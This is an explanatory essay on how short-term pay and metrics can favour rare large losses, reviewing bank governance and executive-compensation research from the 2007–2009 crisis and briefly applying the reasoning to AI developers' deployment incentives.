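# Short-term incentives and losses in a crisis: the evidence from banks and the case of AI developers

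## How a short-term reward can favour a rare large loss

Many firms reward their managers on results that arrive within about a year, such as annual profit, loan volume or the number of daily users. These short-term metrics are easy to count and in most years reflect fairly well how a firm is doing, but they are a poor way to judge a decision that brings a modest gain nearly every year and, rarely, a ruinous loss. Economists call such a small chance of a very large loss a tail risk. A manager whose bonus depends on each year's profit benefits in the ordinary years and may have left the firm before the loss occurs.

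Most of the evidence on whether managers behave this way comes from banks. In the crisis of 2007–2009, large American and European banks lost enormous sums on mortgages after years of high profits and bonuses, and many politicians and economists blamed the bonuses. Others answered that shareholders had wanted the risks too, or that the bankers had misjudged them, at great cost to themselves. That dispute is still open, and it is relevant to companies that develop AI models. These companies compete on users, revenue and speed of release, which show up quickly, but some of the harm their products could do would take longer to appear.

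### Who takes the gain and who takes the loss

A manager runs a company on behalf of its shareholders, who own it and keep whatever remains after it has paid its debts. Creditors have lent it money and expect a fixed sum back; a bank's creditors include its depositors. The public may pay for a rescue through taxes or suffer in a wider slump.

Limited liability is the legal rule that shareholders can lose only what they put in. If a company's losses exceed its shareholders' money (equity), its creditors bear the rest unless the government steps in. The higher the company's leverage, or ratio of debt to equity, the smaller the loss needed to reach that point. Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026), in *Bank Governance*, put the typical ratio for a bank at about ten to one, far above that of most other companies. A fall of roughly a tenth in the value of a bank's loans and investments can therefore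 wipe out its equity.

In the classic account of these incentives, *Agency Costs and the Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why nobody lends $100 million to an entrepreneur who has put in $10,000. They answered that the owner would choose very risky projects, because he would keep most of the winnings while the lenders bore most of the losses. They compared this to playing poker on borrowed money with only a small stake of one's own at risk. The shareholders of an indebted firm hold something like a call option, because they can buy the firm back from its lenders by repaying the debt, or let that right lapse if the firm is worth less than the debt. Larger swings in the firm's value make the option more valuable, since its holder keeps all of the gain from a rise but doesn't have to bear the loss from a fall.

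Suppose the firm must choose between a safe project 1 and a risky project 2. Write V for the value of the whole firm, S for the value of its shares and B for the value of its debt, so that V = S + B. The shareholders' gain from choosing the risky project is then

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂)

The first bracket is the creditors' loss and the second is the loss to the firm as a whole. Whenever the creditors' loss is larger, shareholders profit from a project that makes the firm worth less.

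Jensen and Meckling recognised that lenders who see that an owner could take advantage of them charge more for the loan or write restrictions into it. The owner bears the cost, and so has a reason not to exploit them. This restraint is weak in banking, as Becht and colleagues point out, because insured depositors have no reason to care what the bank does with their money, and the other creditors of a very large bank may count on a government rescue.

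### A worked example

A hypothetical trading position earns $10m in a normal year, but each year it has a 5% chance of losing $300m instead. Its expected value, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, is 0.95 × $10m − 0.05 × $300m = −$5.5m a year, so nobody who had to bear all the gains and losses would want it.

The manager who decides on the position receives 10% of the profit in a good year and nothing in a bad one. The Cato Institute describes bankers' bonuses similarly, as large in good times and small or zero in bad times, with nothing to pay back. The bank has $150m of equity, so its shareholders can lose that much, and the other $150m of the loss falls on creditors or, if the government protects them, on the public. The example leaves out the rest of the bank's business to keep the sums short.

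| | Normal year (95%) | Loss year (5%) | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | +$1m | $0 | +$0.95m |
| Shareholders, after the bonus | +$9m | −$150m | +$1.05m |
| Creditors or the public | $0 | −$150m | −$7.5m |
| All together | +$10m | −$300m | −$5.5m |

The shareholders expect to gain $2m before paying the bonus. They and the manager together decide what the bank does, and both expect to gain from the position even though it destroys value. A manager who holds the position for five years has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of taking home $5m without ever recording a loss.

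The manager has little reason to avoid a large loss because the bonus cannot fall below zero. If the possible loss rose from $300m to $3 billion, the manager would still expect $0.95m, and if the yearly chance of loss rose to 20%, the manager would still expect $0.8m. If the manager had to pay in 10% of any loss, the expected bonus under the original figures would be −$0.55m and the position would no longer be attractive. Shareholders are more sensitive than the manager to the probability of a loss, but they do not care how far it goes beyond $150m. The position pays for everyone taken together only if the yearly chance of loss is below about 3.2%, but it pays for shareholders, even after the bonus, up to about 5.7%. Shareholders would therefore approve bets with a chance of loss between those two figures, even though such bets lose money overall on average.

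Real banks can have thinner capital cushions than this. In testimony to the US Congress, Bebchuk (2009), a professor at Harvard Law School, described a bank with $100 of assets, $90 of deposits and several further layers of debt at the bank and its holding company, leaving only $4 of shareholders' money. A manager who holds those shares loses their full value if the assets fall by $4, and loses nothing more if the assets fall by $40. Options to buy the shares at today's price further encourage risky bets, because the manager loses little on them when a bet fails.

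The returns on a position of this kind look like the result of skill. *The Greenspan Era*, a speech that Rajan (2005) gave as the International Monetary Fund's head of research two years before the crisis, describes a fund manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default. Most of the time the manager collects the premiums, the fund's value stays steady, and its results beat those of rivals who seem to take the same risk. When a borrower defaults, the fund has to pay out on the guarantee. Rajan argued that regular reporting does not help much, because tail risks are the easiest to conceal from people who look at results every quarter.

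### Three explanations of the same loss

Suppose the $300m loss has happened. Three quite different stories could lie behind it, and small changes to the example produce each of them.

If the bank has $300m of equity, its shareholders bear the whole loss. They expect to lose $6.45m a year after the bonus, while the manager still expects to gain $0.95m. This is short-termism, in which managers raise near-term results at the expense of the firm's long-run value to its shareholders. Critics gave a version of this account of the crisis, which Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the managerial incentives hypothesis.

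If the equity is $150m again, the shareholders expect to gain. This is risk-shifting, in which shareholders and managers keep the gains from a risk while creditors, taxpayers or the public bear part of the loss. The shareholders have no complaint against the manager, who did what they would have wanted.

For the last story, suppose the best estimate at the time was a 1% chance of loss each year. The expected value is then +$6.9m, and a careful manager who had to bear the whole result would take the position. If the loss comes anyway, the decision was an honest error. In economists' terms, it was reasonable ex ante, given what people knew when they made it, but disastrous ex post, once the result was known.

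A loss alone therefore cannot prove that the decision was bad. If 900 positions carry a 1% yearly chance of the large loss and 100 carry a 5% chance, then in an average year 9 of the sound positions and 5 of the unsound ones will suffer it. Someone who called all 14 reckless would be wrong about most of them. As Rajan put it, the absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk, so a good record is equally weak evidence of a sound decision. A position with a 5% yearly chance of loss has about a 36% chance of getting through twenty years unharmed, so two decades without a loss do little to distinguish it from a position with a 1% chance.

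The right remedy depends on why the losses happened. To counter short-termism, Bebchuk proposed barring executives from selling their shares for a fixed number of years after earning them, so that they too would lose money if the bank later collapsed. He added that this would not protect creditors, because a manager whose interests match the shareholders' perfectly will still take risks at the creditors' expense. Becht and colleagues argue that a manager who must wait five years for shares still gains when the bank's assets become more volatile, only later, and that policymakers after 2009 addressed the wrong problem. If the losses were honest errors, remedies for short-termism or for risk-taking at creditors' expense would not address the cause, and better information or larger equity buffers would help more.

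Whether managers sold their shares early can help tell the explanations apart. Managers who knowingly accepted later losses for short-term gains should have sold before the bad year. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that bank chief executives did not, and lost heavily, which counts against the idea that they saw the crisis coming. It counts less against risk-shifting. In the example, shareholders expect to gain from the position, so the shares are worth holding, and a manager who holds them loses money along with everyone else if the 5% year comes. Past cash bonuses also complicate the evidence, because a manager can lose heavily on shares and still come out ahead over the whole period.

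Who lost money is also evidence, but shareholders' losses do not show that they opposed the risk, since under risk-shifting they still lose $150m in the bad year. Better evidence comes from comparing firms or from tracking prices when the rules change, and Becht and colleagues collect several such studies. In the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, savings institutions without shareholders took significantly less risk than those with them. When regulators restricted large American banks' payouts to shareholders in 2020, the value of the banks' shares fell and the value of their debt rose. The opposite happened when regulators relaxed the limits. This is roughly what one would expect if payouts move risk from shareholders to creditors.

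The incentive to take risks is strongest when shareholders have almost nothing left to lose. Economists call risk-taking in this position "gambling for resurrection". Becht and colleagues give the example of a bank with assets of $30 and debts of $30. It spends $10 on a project that has a 10% chance of returning $80 and otherwise returns nothing. On average, the shareholders gain $7 and the creditors lose $9. New Century, an American mortgage lender, seems to have done something similar. After higher interest rates damaged its loan portfolio in 2004, it moved into loans that depended even more on house prices and raised its payout ratio from 5% to 90%. However, one study of fragile Italian banks found that they cut risk in a crisis. Becht and colleagues correctly reply that a bank can reduce its overall risk and still shift what remains onto creditors, but this also makes risk-shifting harder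 to disprove.

The most direct clue to whether a loss was an honest error is who knew about the danger beforehand. Internal warnings, overruled risk managers or a private risk estimate of 5% alongside a public one of 1% would all count against honest error. Ignorance does not automatically count in favour of it, because a manager whose bonus depends on the position has little reason to commission a study that would find the higher risk. It also matters whether checks that the firm could easily have made would have revealed the danger, and whether anyone had a reason to skip them.

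### Why well-meaning managers may do it too

Investors who watch quarterly results can push even a conscientious manager in the same direction as a bonus does. One objection is that rational investors would recognise when a company raises this year's earnings at the expense of later ones, so its share price would not rise and managers would have no reason to do it.

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may raise current earnings at the expense of later ones even when investors are not fooled. In his model, investors cannot see a firm's underlying earning power, so they estimate it from reported earnings. The manager can add an amount b to this year's earnings, for example by spending less time on clients or by raising prices that were kept low to win customers. Next year's earnings then fall by c(b), which is more than b plus a fair return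 on it. Investors cannot observe b, but they know that managers do this and mark down every firm's earnings to allow for it. If a manager abstains, the firm is marked down anyway and looks weaker than it is. All managers therefore inflate their earnings, which leaves the firms worse off. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves everybody worse off.

The size of the distortion comes out as

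c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here c′(b) is what the manager will sacrifice next year for one more dollar this year, r is the return that shareholders require, π is the fraction of the manager's shares that will be sold at today's price, and α is the weight of current earnings in investors' forecasts. If π is zero, the manager gives up 1 + r, which is the efficient amount. With invented values of 10% for r, 10% for π and 0.5 for α, the manager gives up $1.83 next year for one more dollar now, when the efficient amount is $1.10. A takeover threat or a need to raise money by selling new shares has the same effect as a larger π.

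Young companies may escape some of this, because their present earnings are a poor guide to their future and α is therefore small. Stein reports a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." If α is zero, the $1.83 falls to $1.22.

Short holding periods do not by themselves cause the problem. As *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out, a trader can profit from a good long-term investment as soon as the share price reflects it, long before it pays off. The theory is also hard to test, because the spending that managers are most likely to cut does not appear as a separate line in the accounts. Surveys help a little. According to *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented*, firms demand higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justifies, and pass up profitable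 ones to meet earnings targets. Stein's model contains no rare disasters, and the cost in it arrives the next year. But a hidden tail risk can also lift reported earnings without outsiders noticing, and the losses usually take longer to arrive, so the argument extends to it fairly naturally.

Shareholders may even ask for short-term behaviour. *Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets* (Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) drops the assumption that investors agree about what a company is worth. A share then has extra value because its owner may later sell it to somebody more optimistic. Today's shareholders can gain by paying the manager for a high share price soon, even if this lowers the company's long-run value, and then selling. Shareholders who buy late or stay lose money. *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets* (Huang, Chang and colleagues,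 2021) tests this using a change in American rules that made it easier to bet against shares, which lets pessimists pull down an inflated price. Short-term incentives in chief executives' pay became weaker after the change, as the theory predicts.

### Why many firms take the same risk at once

If only one bank held the position in the example, it would be a problem for that bank's creditors, but a crisis needs many banks with similar positions. There are reasons to expect them. Investors judge fund managers against one another, and Rajan observed that copying rivals insures a manager against falling behind them. If they all suffer large losses, the manager can blame the general crash and find another job. The risk may also grow as more firms take it. In the paper behind the speech, Rajan wrote of small-probability risks that financial firms' "own collective behavior makes more likely". The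 5% risk in the example would rise if every bank held the position and all tried to sell it in the same week.

The prospect of a government rescue gives banks another reason to take the risks that other banks are taking. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, note that some rescue tools, such as very low interest rates, affect the entire economy. Much of their cost is the same however many banks they save, so a central bank will use them only when a large part of the industry is in trouble. A bank is therefore more likely to be rescued if it takes the same risks as everyone else than if it takes a risk alone. In the model, banks choose to make their risks as similar as possible: "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." Farhi and Tirole quote Charles Prince, who said in the summer of 2007, when he was chief executive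 of Citigroup, that "as long as the music is playing, you have to get up and dance."

*Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (2014) accepts that expected rescues encourage banks to take risks, but argues that they also protect a careful bank from being brought down by other banks' failures. A bank with that protection has more reason to monitor its own loans closely, because its care is less likely to be wasted.

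### What would have to be true of an AI developer

The mechanism does not depend on mortgages, so an AI developer would have the same incentive if its decision-makers gained from a metric that they can read early. The most likely ones are deployment metrics, which are short-term measures of a released product, such as users, return visits, ratings, revenue, or which of two versions users prefer in a live comparison. The reward need not be a bonus. In Stein's model, a company that must soon sell new shares has the same reason to look good now, and a developer that depends on repeated funding rounds is in that position.

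The loss would also have to come late, and rarely enough that a run of good figures is weak evidence that the risk is low. The rare condition that turns a tail risk into an actual loss is called the bad state. For a bank, it is a credit crisis. For an AI developer, it could be a serious incident, or a fall in demand or funding after the company has committed to heavy spending. A fault that drives users away within days would not qualify, because its effect would already show in the metric.

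Finally, for risk-shifting to occur, an outsider such as a lender, supplier, taxpayer or bystander would have to bear part of the loss. If the company's own shareholders bore all of it, the incentives could at worst produce short-termism, with managers or early investors gaining at the expense of those who stay. Risk-shifting can occur without heavy borrowing, because limited liability protects the owners of even a debt-free company if the harm it does to others exceeds what the company is worth. Unlike Jensen and Meckling's lenders, the people who suffer that harm never had a chance to charge for the risk.

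## Bank boards and the losses of 2007–2009

Shareholders elect a board of directors to hire the chief executive, set their pay and approve the company's largest risks. If bank managers before 2007 gambled at their shareholders' expense, the boards that looked after shareholders best should have prevented some of the gambling, and their banks should have lost less. Many people in authority thought boards had failed. The official American inquiry into the crisis, quoted in Stulz's *Risk management, the global financial crisis and regulatory reform*, blamed "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" at many large institutions.

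Rival banks in the same country fared very differently. By January 2008 Citigroup had reported $18 billion of losses on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit records, while JP Morgan Chase had reported $1.3 billion. In Switzerland, UBS had lost $13.5 billion and Credit Suisse $1 billion. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, use these comparisons to argue that loose monetary policy and other economy-wide causes cannot fully explain the losses.

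### The banks that lost most

*The credit crisis around the globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) compared 164 banks in 32 countries, each with assets of more than $50 billion at the end of 2006. It measured the return, in dollars, from holding each bank's shares from the start of July 2007 to the end of December 2008. The average was a loss of 51.84%, according to *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis* (Todesco). Shareholders of the worst bank lost 99.5%, and those of the best gained 29.14%.

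The banks that did worst in the crisis had done unusually well in 2006. The table compares the 25% of banks with the lowest returns in the crisis to the 25% with the highest. The share returns come from Todesco and the balance-sheet figures from Stulz.

| Average for each group | Worst quarter | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share return, 2006 | +38.7% | +26.0% |
| Share return, July 2007 to December 2008 | −85.2% | −15.2% |
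| Tier 1 capital ratio | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| Deposits as a share of assets | 50.1% | 69.7% |
| Share of income from sources other than interest | 43.6% | 34.0% |

An investor who put $100 into the worst group at the start of 2006 and earned its average returns would have had about $139 a year later and, leaving aside the first half of 2007, about $20 by the end of 2008. In the best group, the same $100 would have grown to $126 and then fallen to about $107. Anyone who judged the banks by their share prices at the end of 2006 would have preferred the worst group.

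An earlier version of the study, *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2009), covers 98 banks in 20 countries. Among banks in the same country with similar balance sheets, each extra percentage point of share-price return in 2006 was associated with a return about 0.7 percentage points lower during the crisis. But when Beltratti and Stulz widened the sample to banks with more than $10 billion of assets, the 2006 return no longer reliably predicted the crisis return. The reversal seems to have occurred mainly among the largest banks.

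Funding explains part of the difference. Insured depositors can leave their money where it is during a panic. Lenders in the money markets make loans that the bank must renew every few days or weeks. If they decline to renew them, the bank has to sell assets at low prices or find new shareholders. Beltratti and Stulz report strong support for this account in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (2012), their summary of the research. Banks did better if they had more deposits, less fragile funding, and more Tier 1 capital as a proportion of their assets, weighted by risk. Tier 1 is the highest-quality capital that regulators count, and is mostly shareholders' equity. Banks also did better in countries that had a current account surplus or whose banks had little exposure to the United States.

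Banks with more capital did much better in the crisis. In the 98-bank sample, a Tier 1 ratio 1.8 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with a crisis return 14.71 points higher. Some of this is the effect of leverage, since a thinly capitalised bank would have had a worse share return than its rivals even if its loans had been no worse.

Regulation mattered less than many people expected, except for rules that limited what banks could do, such as restrictions on dealing in securities, insurance or real estate. Banks under tighter limits lost less, but Beltratti and Stulz found no evidence that these banks had been less risky beforehand. They suggest that the limits kept the banks out of businesses that unexpectedly went wrong.

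### How the boards scored

Beltratti and Stulz judged the boards using data from a commercial rating service that investors consult. The 2009 version used 25 items, such as the independence of the directors, the make-up of the board's committees, and the board's size and transparency. A board got one point for each item on which it met the rating service's standard. They call a board with a high score "shareholder-friendly", meaning that it does well on the usual measures of good governance. The 98 banks scored between 6 and 21, with an average of about 12. The 164-bank version used a yes-or-no indicator of whether the board was shareholder-friendly, according to Beltratti and Stulz's slides, which keep the 2009 title.

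Among the 98 banks, those with higher board scores had lower returns. When only banks in the same country are compared, each additional point on the score went with a return 5.04 percentage points lower. The quarter of banks with the worst returns had an average score of 13.80, and the quarter with the best returns averaged 10.84. That gap of about three points corresponds to about 15 of the 71 percentage points separating the two groups' returns. The estimate barely changes after accounting for capital, deposits and past share returns. In a comparison across countries that allows for their regulations, it falls to about 3 percentage points per point of score but remains statistically significant.

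The result also appears in the 164-bank version, where the board was the only aspect of governance with a significant effect. strategy+business' *The Limits of Good Governance in the Great Recession* adds that the findings held for a wider group of 387 banks with assets above $10 billion. The evidence is slightly weaker for smaller banks. In one check on the 2009 version's wider sample, leaving out three countries with a single bank each made the board effect insignificant.

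The losses are unlikely to have caused the board scores, because banks would have had to foresee the crisis when they chose their boards. A more plausible worry is that good boards made managers admit bad news sooner. If so, their banks should have suffered less in the month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, when investors widely feared hidden losses. Beltratti and Stulz found that higher board scores went with lower returns in that month too. This is evidence against the worry, but it is not decisive, because a direct comparison of the best- and worst-performing banks in that month shows no clear difference in their boards.

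The banks' accounts provide better evidence than their share prices, because writedowns are more closely tied to the original bad decisions. Writedowns are reductions in the recorded value of assets that have gone bad. Beltratti and Stulz collected writedown figures for 41 banks in 11 countries and found that banks with higher board scores wrote down more in proportion to their assets. The sample is small, and they advise caution. Still, banks with shareholder-friendly boards would be unlikely to have larger writedowns if they had taken less risk, unless they also recognized losses much sooner.

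### Why higher-rated boards did worse

Shareholders' control of bank boards did not protect them from losses. This is the opposite of what we would expect if short-termism were simply a matter of managers escaping the board's control and harming shareholders. But a board could serve its shareholders well and still encourage short-termism if those shareholders planned to sell soon, like those in the model of Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong. Such a board would push managers to favor short-term results, and its bank might well do very well in 2006 and very badly in 2008. The result about boards is therefore evidence that managers had not escaped control, but it is much weaker evidence about the time horizon of the people in control.

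Beltratti and Stulz think these boards did what they believed would make shareholders richer, "perhaps by taking advantage of implicit or explicit governmental guarantees", in a passage quoted by strategy+business. That would be risk-shifting, because the guarantor bears part of the loss. But in the 2009 version they also compare the crisis to a tsunami that struck banks because of qualities the market had valued the year before, such as a successful business in packaging and selling loans. That would make the losses the result of an honest error, and the share returns are consistent with either explanation.

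The case for honest error leans partly on the risk measures of 2006, which did a poor job of picking out the banks that would later lose most. One of them is the distance to default, which Beltratti and Stulz define as

distance to default = (ROA + CAR) / σ(ROA)

Here ROA is the return on assets, CAR is the ratio of capital to assets, and σ(ROA) is the volatility of the return on assets. The distance is the number of standard deviations that a bank's profits would have to fall below their average to wipe out its capital. A bank with profits of 1% of assets, capital of 6% and volatility of 0.5% has a distance of 14. The banks that came through the crisis best had lower distances in 2006 than the banks that later collapsed, so by this measure they were closer to failure.

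This is weaker evidence of innocence than it may seem. A bank that takes on a tail risk reports steady profits until the loss arrives, so σ(ROA) is small and the distance is large. If the volatility in the example halves, the distance doubles to 28 with no extra capital. The trading position in the earlier worked example, which made $10m in every normal year, would have looked almost perfectly safe by this formula. A tail risk would make the measure misleading whether or not the managers knew about it.

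Some of the danger may also have been foreseeable from how banks fared in the financial crisis of 1998. Stulz (2012), in later slides also titled *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, describes work with Fahlenbrach and Prilmeier which found that, for a large bank, each percentage point of lower return in 1998 predicted a return one point lower in the later crisis. The banks that did badly both times had fragile funding. Their boards may still have judged that the good years in between were worth the risk of another loss, which would be reasonable for shareholders if other people would bear part of that loss.

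Researchers have had trouble showing what the shareholder-friendly boards did differently. According to strategy+business, they invested more heavily in highly rated subprime securities. These are claims on a pool of mortgages that pay out before the other claims on the pool, and credit-rating agencies had judged them very safe. Stulz's research with Erel and Nadauld on American banks does not support this explanation. Neither a governance index nor the size of bonuses relative to salaries predicted which banks held the securities. The best predictor was whether a bank was active in creating them, which suggests that some banks were left holding part of what they made. The typical bank held only 0.15% of its assets in these securities at the end of 2006, while Citigroup held 5.75%. Banks with larger holdings did worse in the crisis.

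### Independent directors and large investors

Erkens and colleagues studied how a bank's governance leads to its losses. Their sample was 296 financial firms from 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion of assets. It included 100 insurers and 19 brokerages as well as banks. They measured share returns from January 2007 to September 2008, just before the large government rescues, and kept firms that disappeared during that period, such as Lehman Brothers. The average return was −29%. Returns were lower at firms with a larger proportion of independent directors and at firms where institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds owned more of the shares. Having a single large shareholder made no clear difference.

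Risk explains the finding on institutional investors. Erkens and colleagues found that firms with more institutional shareholders were riskier before the crisis, as measured by the volatility of their shares and an estimate by the rating company Moody's of how likely they were to default. A diversified fund can afford to lose its stake in one bank, but the bank's managers may lose their jobs and much of their wealth if it fails. Investors may well have wanted more risk than the managers did. Erkens and colleagues cite a study by DeYoung and others which found that, between 2000 and 2006, banks changed their chief executives' pay to encourage them to pursue new opportunities such as securitisation, the packaging of loans for sale.

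This finding supports the view that shareholders wanted the risk. The measures date from before the crisis, so the finding does not depend on hindsight, as a comparison of losses would. It is less certain whether institutions pushed banks to take more risk or bought shares in banks that were already taking it. The data also group all institutions together, so a pension fund that holds shares for twenty years counts the same as a fund that sells within months. The finding therefore cannot show that the owners were impatient.

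Independent directors had no such link with earlier risk. Firms with more of them had lower returns because they raised more new equity during the crisis. When Erkens and colleagues left out the firms that had raised equity, the link between independent directors and low returns was no longer significant.

Raising equity in a crisis can hurt existing shareholders even when it makes the firm safer. Suppose a firm owes $100 and its assets will be worth either $120 or $80, with equal chances. Its shareholders will get $20 or nothing, so their shares are worth $10. The creditors will get $100 or $80, so the debt is worth $90. The firm now sells $10 of new shares and keeps the money in cash, so its assets will be worth $130 or $90. The debt is now worth $95 and all the shares together are worth $15. The new investors paid $10, so their shares must be worth $10. That leaves the old shareholders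 with $5, half of what they had, and the $5 they lost has gone to the creditors.

Market prices moved as this example implies. In the three days around an announcement that a firm would sell new shares, its share price fell by more than the market's movements explain. The cost of insuring its debt against default also fell, which means its creditors had become safer. Firms that raised more equity were also less likely to disappear during the crisis than similar firms. Their later returns were no better, although Erkens and colleagues suggest that government rescues may have helped the other firms catch up.

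A low share return at a firm with independent directors therefore does not prove that the firm was reckless. The directors may have protected creditors at shareholders' expense, which is the opposite of risk-shifting and probably benefited the public. A board judged only on its share price would have had a reason to delay that decision.

This complicates the earlier result, since Beltratti and Stulz's board score includes independence. Some of the poor returns at banks with high scores could reflect new equity rather than bad bets. Beltratti and Stulz tested this in 41 banks and found that, for a given amount of writedowns, banks with higher board scores did not raise more capital, but banks with more powerful supervisors did. The sample may have been too small to reveal a link with board scores, and a 25-item score is not the same as the proportion of outside directors. Erkens and colleagues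 also used a loose definition of independence, counting any director who was not a full-time employee, which would include a retired executive of the same bank. Both studies found that these boards did not save their shareholders money, but they give different explanations.

### Who watched the risks

General measures of board quality may miss whether anyone with authority understood the risks and could object to them, which matters most in a bank. Before the crisis, many banks had no chief risk officer, an executive whose job is to measure the firm's risks and keep them within limits. Instead, they had a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance director.

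Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability in the crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. The usual measures of governance had mostly no effect or a harmful one. The reporting line might matter because a risk officer who answers to the chief executive has to warn the person whose bonus may depend on ignoring the warning.

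Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength of risk management at American bank holding companies. According to Stulz, their index reflects whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive and among the five best paid, and how central the role was. It also covers how often the board's risk committee met and whether any of its members had relevant experience. Banks that scored well before the crisis had less tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. However, the index could partly reflect existing caution, since a cautious bank may be more willing to pay a risk officer well.

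A study of mortgages by Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, which Stulz also describes, partly avoids this difficulty by comparing almost identical borrowers. American lenders rate borrowers with a credit score called FICO, and loans to people with a score of 620 or more were easier to package and sell. Borrowers just above 620 had slightly better credit than those just below it but fell behind on their payments more often, probably because lenders checked less carefully when they expected to sell the loan. This difference disappeared at lenders that paid the chief risk officer more in relation to other executives. A strong risk officer seems to have made lenders more careful even when someone else would bear the loss.

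Risk officers have little power over decisions made at the top of a bank. Stulz points out that banks set limits on their traders but not on their own strategy. His example is the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which led the $98.5 billion takeover of the Dutch bank ABN Amro in October 2007. An investment banker warned that there was "stuff in here we can't even value". Fred Goodwin, who ran RBS, told him to stop being "such a bean counter". Dismissing a warning like this is evidence against honest error.

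Financial expertise on the board does not by itself protect a bank either. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* that American banks with more independent directors from a finance background took more risk in the years before the crisis and did worse during it. These directors presumably understood the risks better than most, so ignorance is not a convincing explanation. Minton and colleagues conclude that the directors supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. This need not conflict with the findings on risk officers, because directors serve shareholders, who may want more risk, whereas risk officers are employed to notice and limit it.

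Adams (2009), in *Governance and the financial crisis*, found that American banks which received government capital under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the rescue fund of October 2008, had more independent boards than other banks. Beltratti and Stulz take this as support for their result, but the support is rather weak. Taking the money did not prove that a bank was failing, because the US Treasury pressed the largest banks to accept it even if they did not want it. If Erkens and colleagues are right, independent directors may also have been quicker to accept new capital.

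### What share returns leave out

Nearly all of these studies measure banks' performance by share prices, which reflect only shareholders' losses. The 98 banks in the 2009 study had average equity of about 6% of assets. At a bank with that much equity, a 6% fall and a 15% fall in the value of its assets would both wipe out the shareholders and so produce the same share return, but only the larger fall would cause losses for creditors or taxpayers. Share returns are therefore least informative about the banks that caused the largest losses for others.

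Rescues distort the comparison further. A government guarantee can hold up a bank's share price, so a bank that costs the public a great deal may look better than one that fixed its own problems by selling new shares. Share prices also leave out some of the harm to people outside the bank. Beltratti and Stulz found that banks with shareholder-friendly boards cut their lending more during the crisis. This may have been prudent for the banks, but it would have hurt their borrowers and the borrowers' employees.

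The choice of banks affects the results too. Beltratti and Stulz's sample includes only banks with deposits worth at least 20% of their assets. In his discussion of the study, Gorton points out that this rule excludes Northern Rock, the British mortgage lender that relied on market funding and suffered a run in September 2007. Leaving out the banks that depended most on market funding probably makes that funding look less dangerous than it was.

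None of the scores measures short-term pressure directly. A rating service can count outside directors and committee members, but it cannot see whether the board asked the chief executive for higher profits by next quarter. A bank owned mainly by short-term traders might score better than one controlled by a family that plans to keep it for generations. To test for short-term pressure properly, researchers would need to know how long shareholders planned to hold their shares, or which results the board rewarded.

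Research since 2012 has not reversed the main finding, though not every study agrees with it. Other researchers built their own index of board quality and found that banks with higher scores had better returns in the crisis, so the result depends partly on what the index contains. *Corporate Governance and Bank Insolvency Risk*, by Anginer and several co-authors, relies less on returns from a single period. It found that, across many countries, banks with more shareholder-friendly governance had more volatile assets, more bad loans and less tangible capital. They took more risk when the economy was growing rapidly, which is when short-term results look best.

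Anginer and his co-authors also estimated how much each bank gained from the prospect of government protection. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to measuring risk-shifting, and Becht and colleagues make a similar case in their 2026 review. The estimated gain was larger at banks with better governance, and this link was strongest among large banks, which governments are least willing to let fail.

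## What bank chief executives owned, earned and lost

Before the crisis, many corporate governance experts thought a chief executive with a large shareholding would run a bank carefully, because he would lose money along with the other shareholders if it did badly. Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested this on 95 American banks by comparing what each chief executive earned and owned at the end of 2006 with how the bank fared from July 2007 to the end of 2008.

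The sample included Citigroup and the largest investment banks, but half the banks had assets under $15.5 billion. The median chief executive received $2.5 million in 2006 and held shares and options worth $35.6 million. Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers and James Cayne of Bear Stearns held far more than the rest, with stakes worth $912 million and $1.06 billion respectively.

### What a 1% rise in the share price was worth

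To measure how much each chief executive stood to gain or lose, Fahlenbrach and Stulz calculated how many dollars he would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%:

dollar gain = 0.01 × share price × (shares held + Δ × options held)

An option's delta (Δ) is how much its value rises when the share price rises by one dollar. Delta is close to 1 if the option lets its holder buy shares far below today's price, and close to 0 if the option is unlikely to be worth using. If the share price rose by 1%, a chief executive with a million shares priced at $40 and 500,000 options with a delta of 0.8 would gain $560,000.

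The median gain was about $468,000. A fall of just over 5% in the share price would therefore have cost the typical chief executive as much as the median pay for the year. If large stakes discouraged dangerous risks, the banks whose chief executives had the most to lose should have done best in the crisis.

At banks where the chief executive's dollar gain was one standard deviation higher, or about 4.7 times as large, share returns during the crisis were 9.6 percentage points lower and return on equity (profit as a proportion of shareholders' money) was 10.5 points lower. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think that chief executives with large stakes took risks that looked profitable for shareholders at the time but turned out very badly.

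The size of this effect is less certain than it appears from the figures. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found no reliable link between share returns and the percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned. The dollar gain is this percentage multiplied by the bank's market value and by 1%. Their main comparison already allows for market value, so the two measures should give nearly the same answer. It is safer to conclude that large stakes did not protect banks than that they harmed them.

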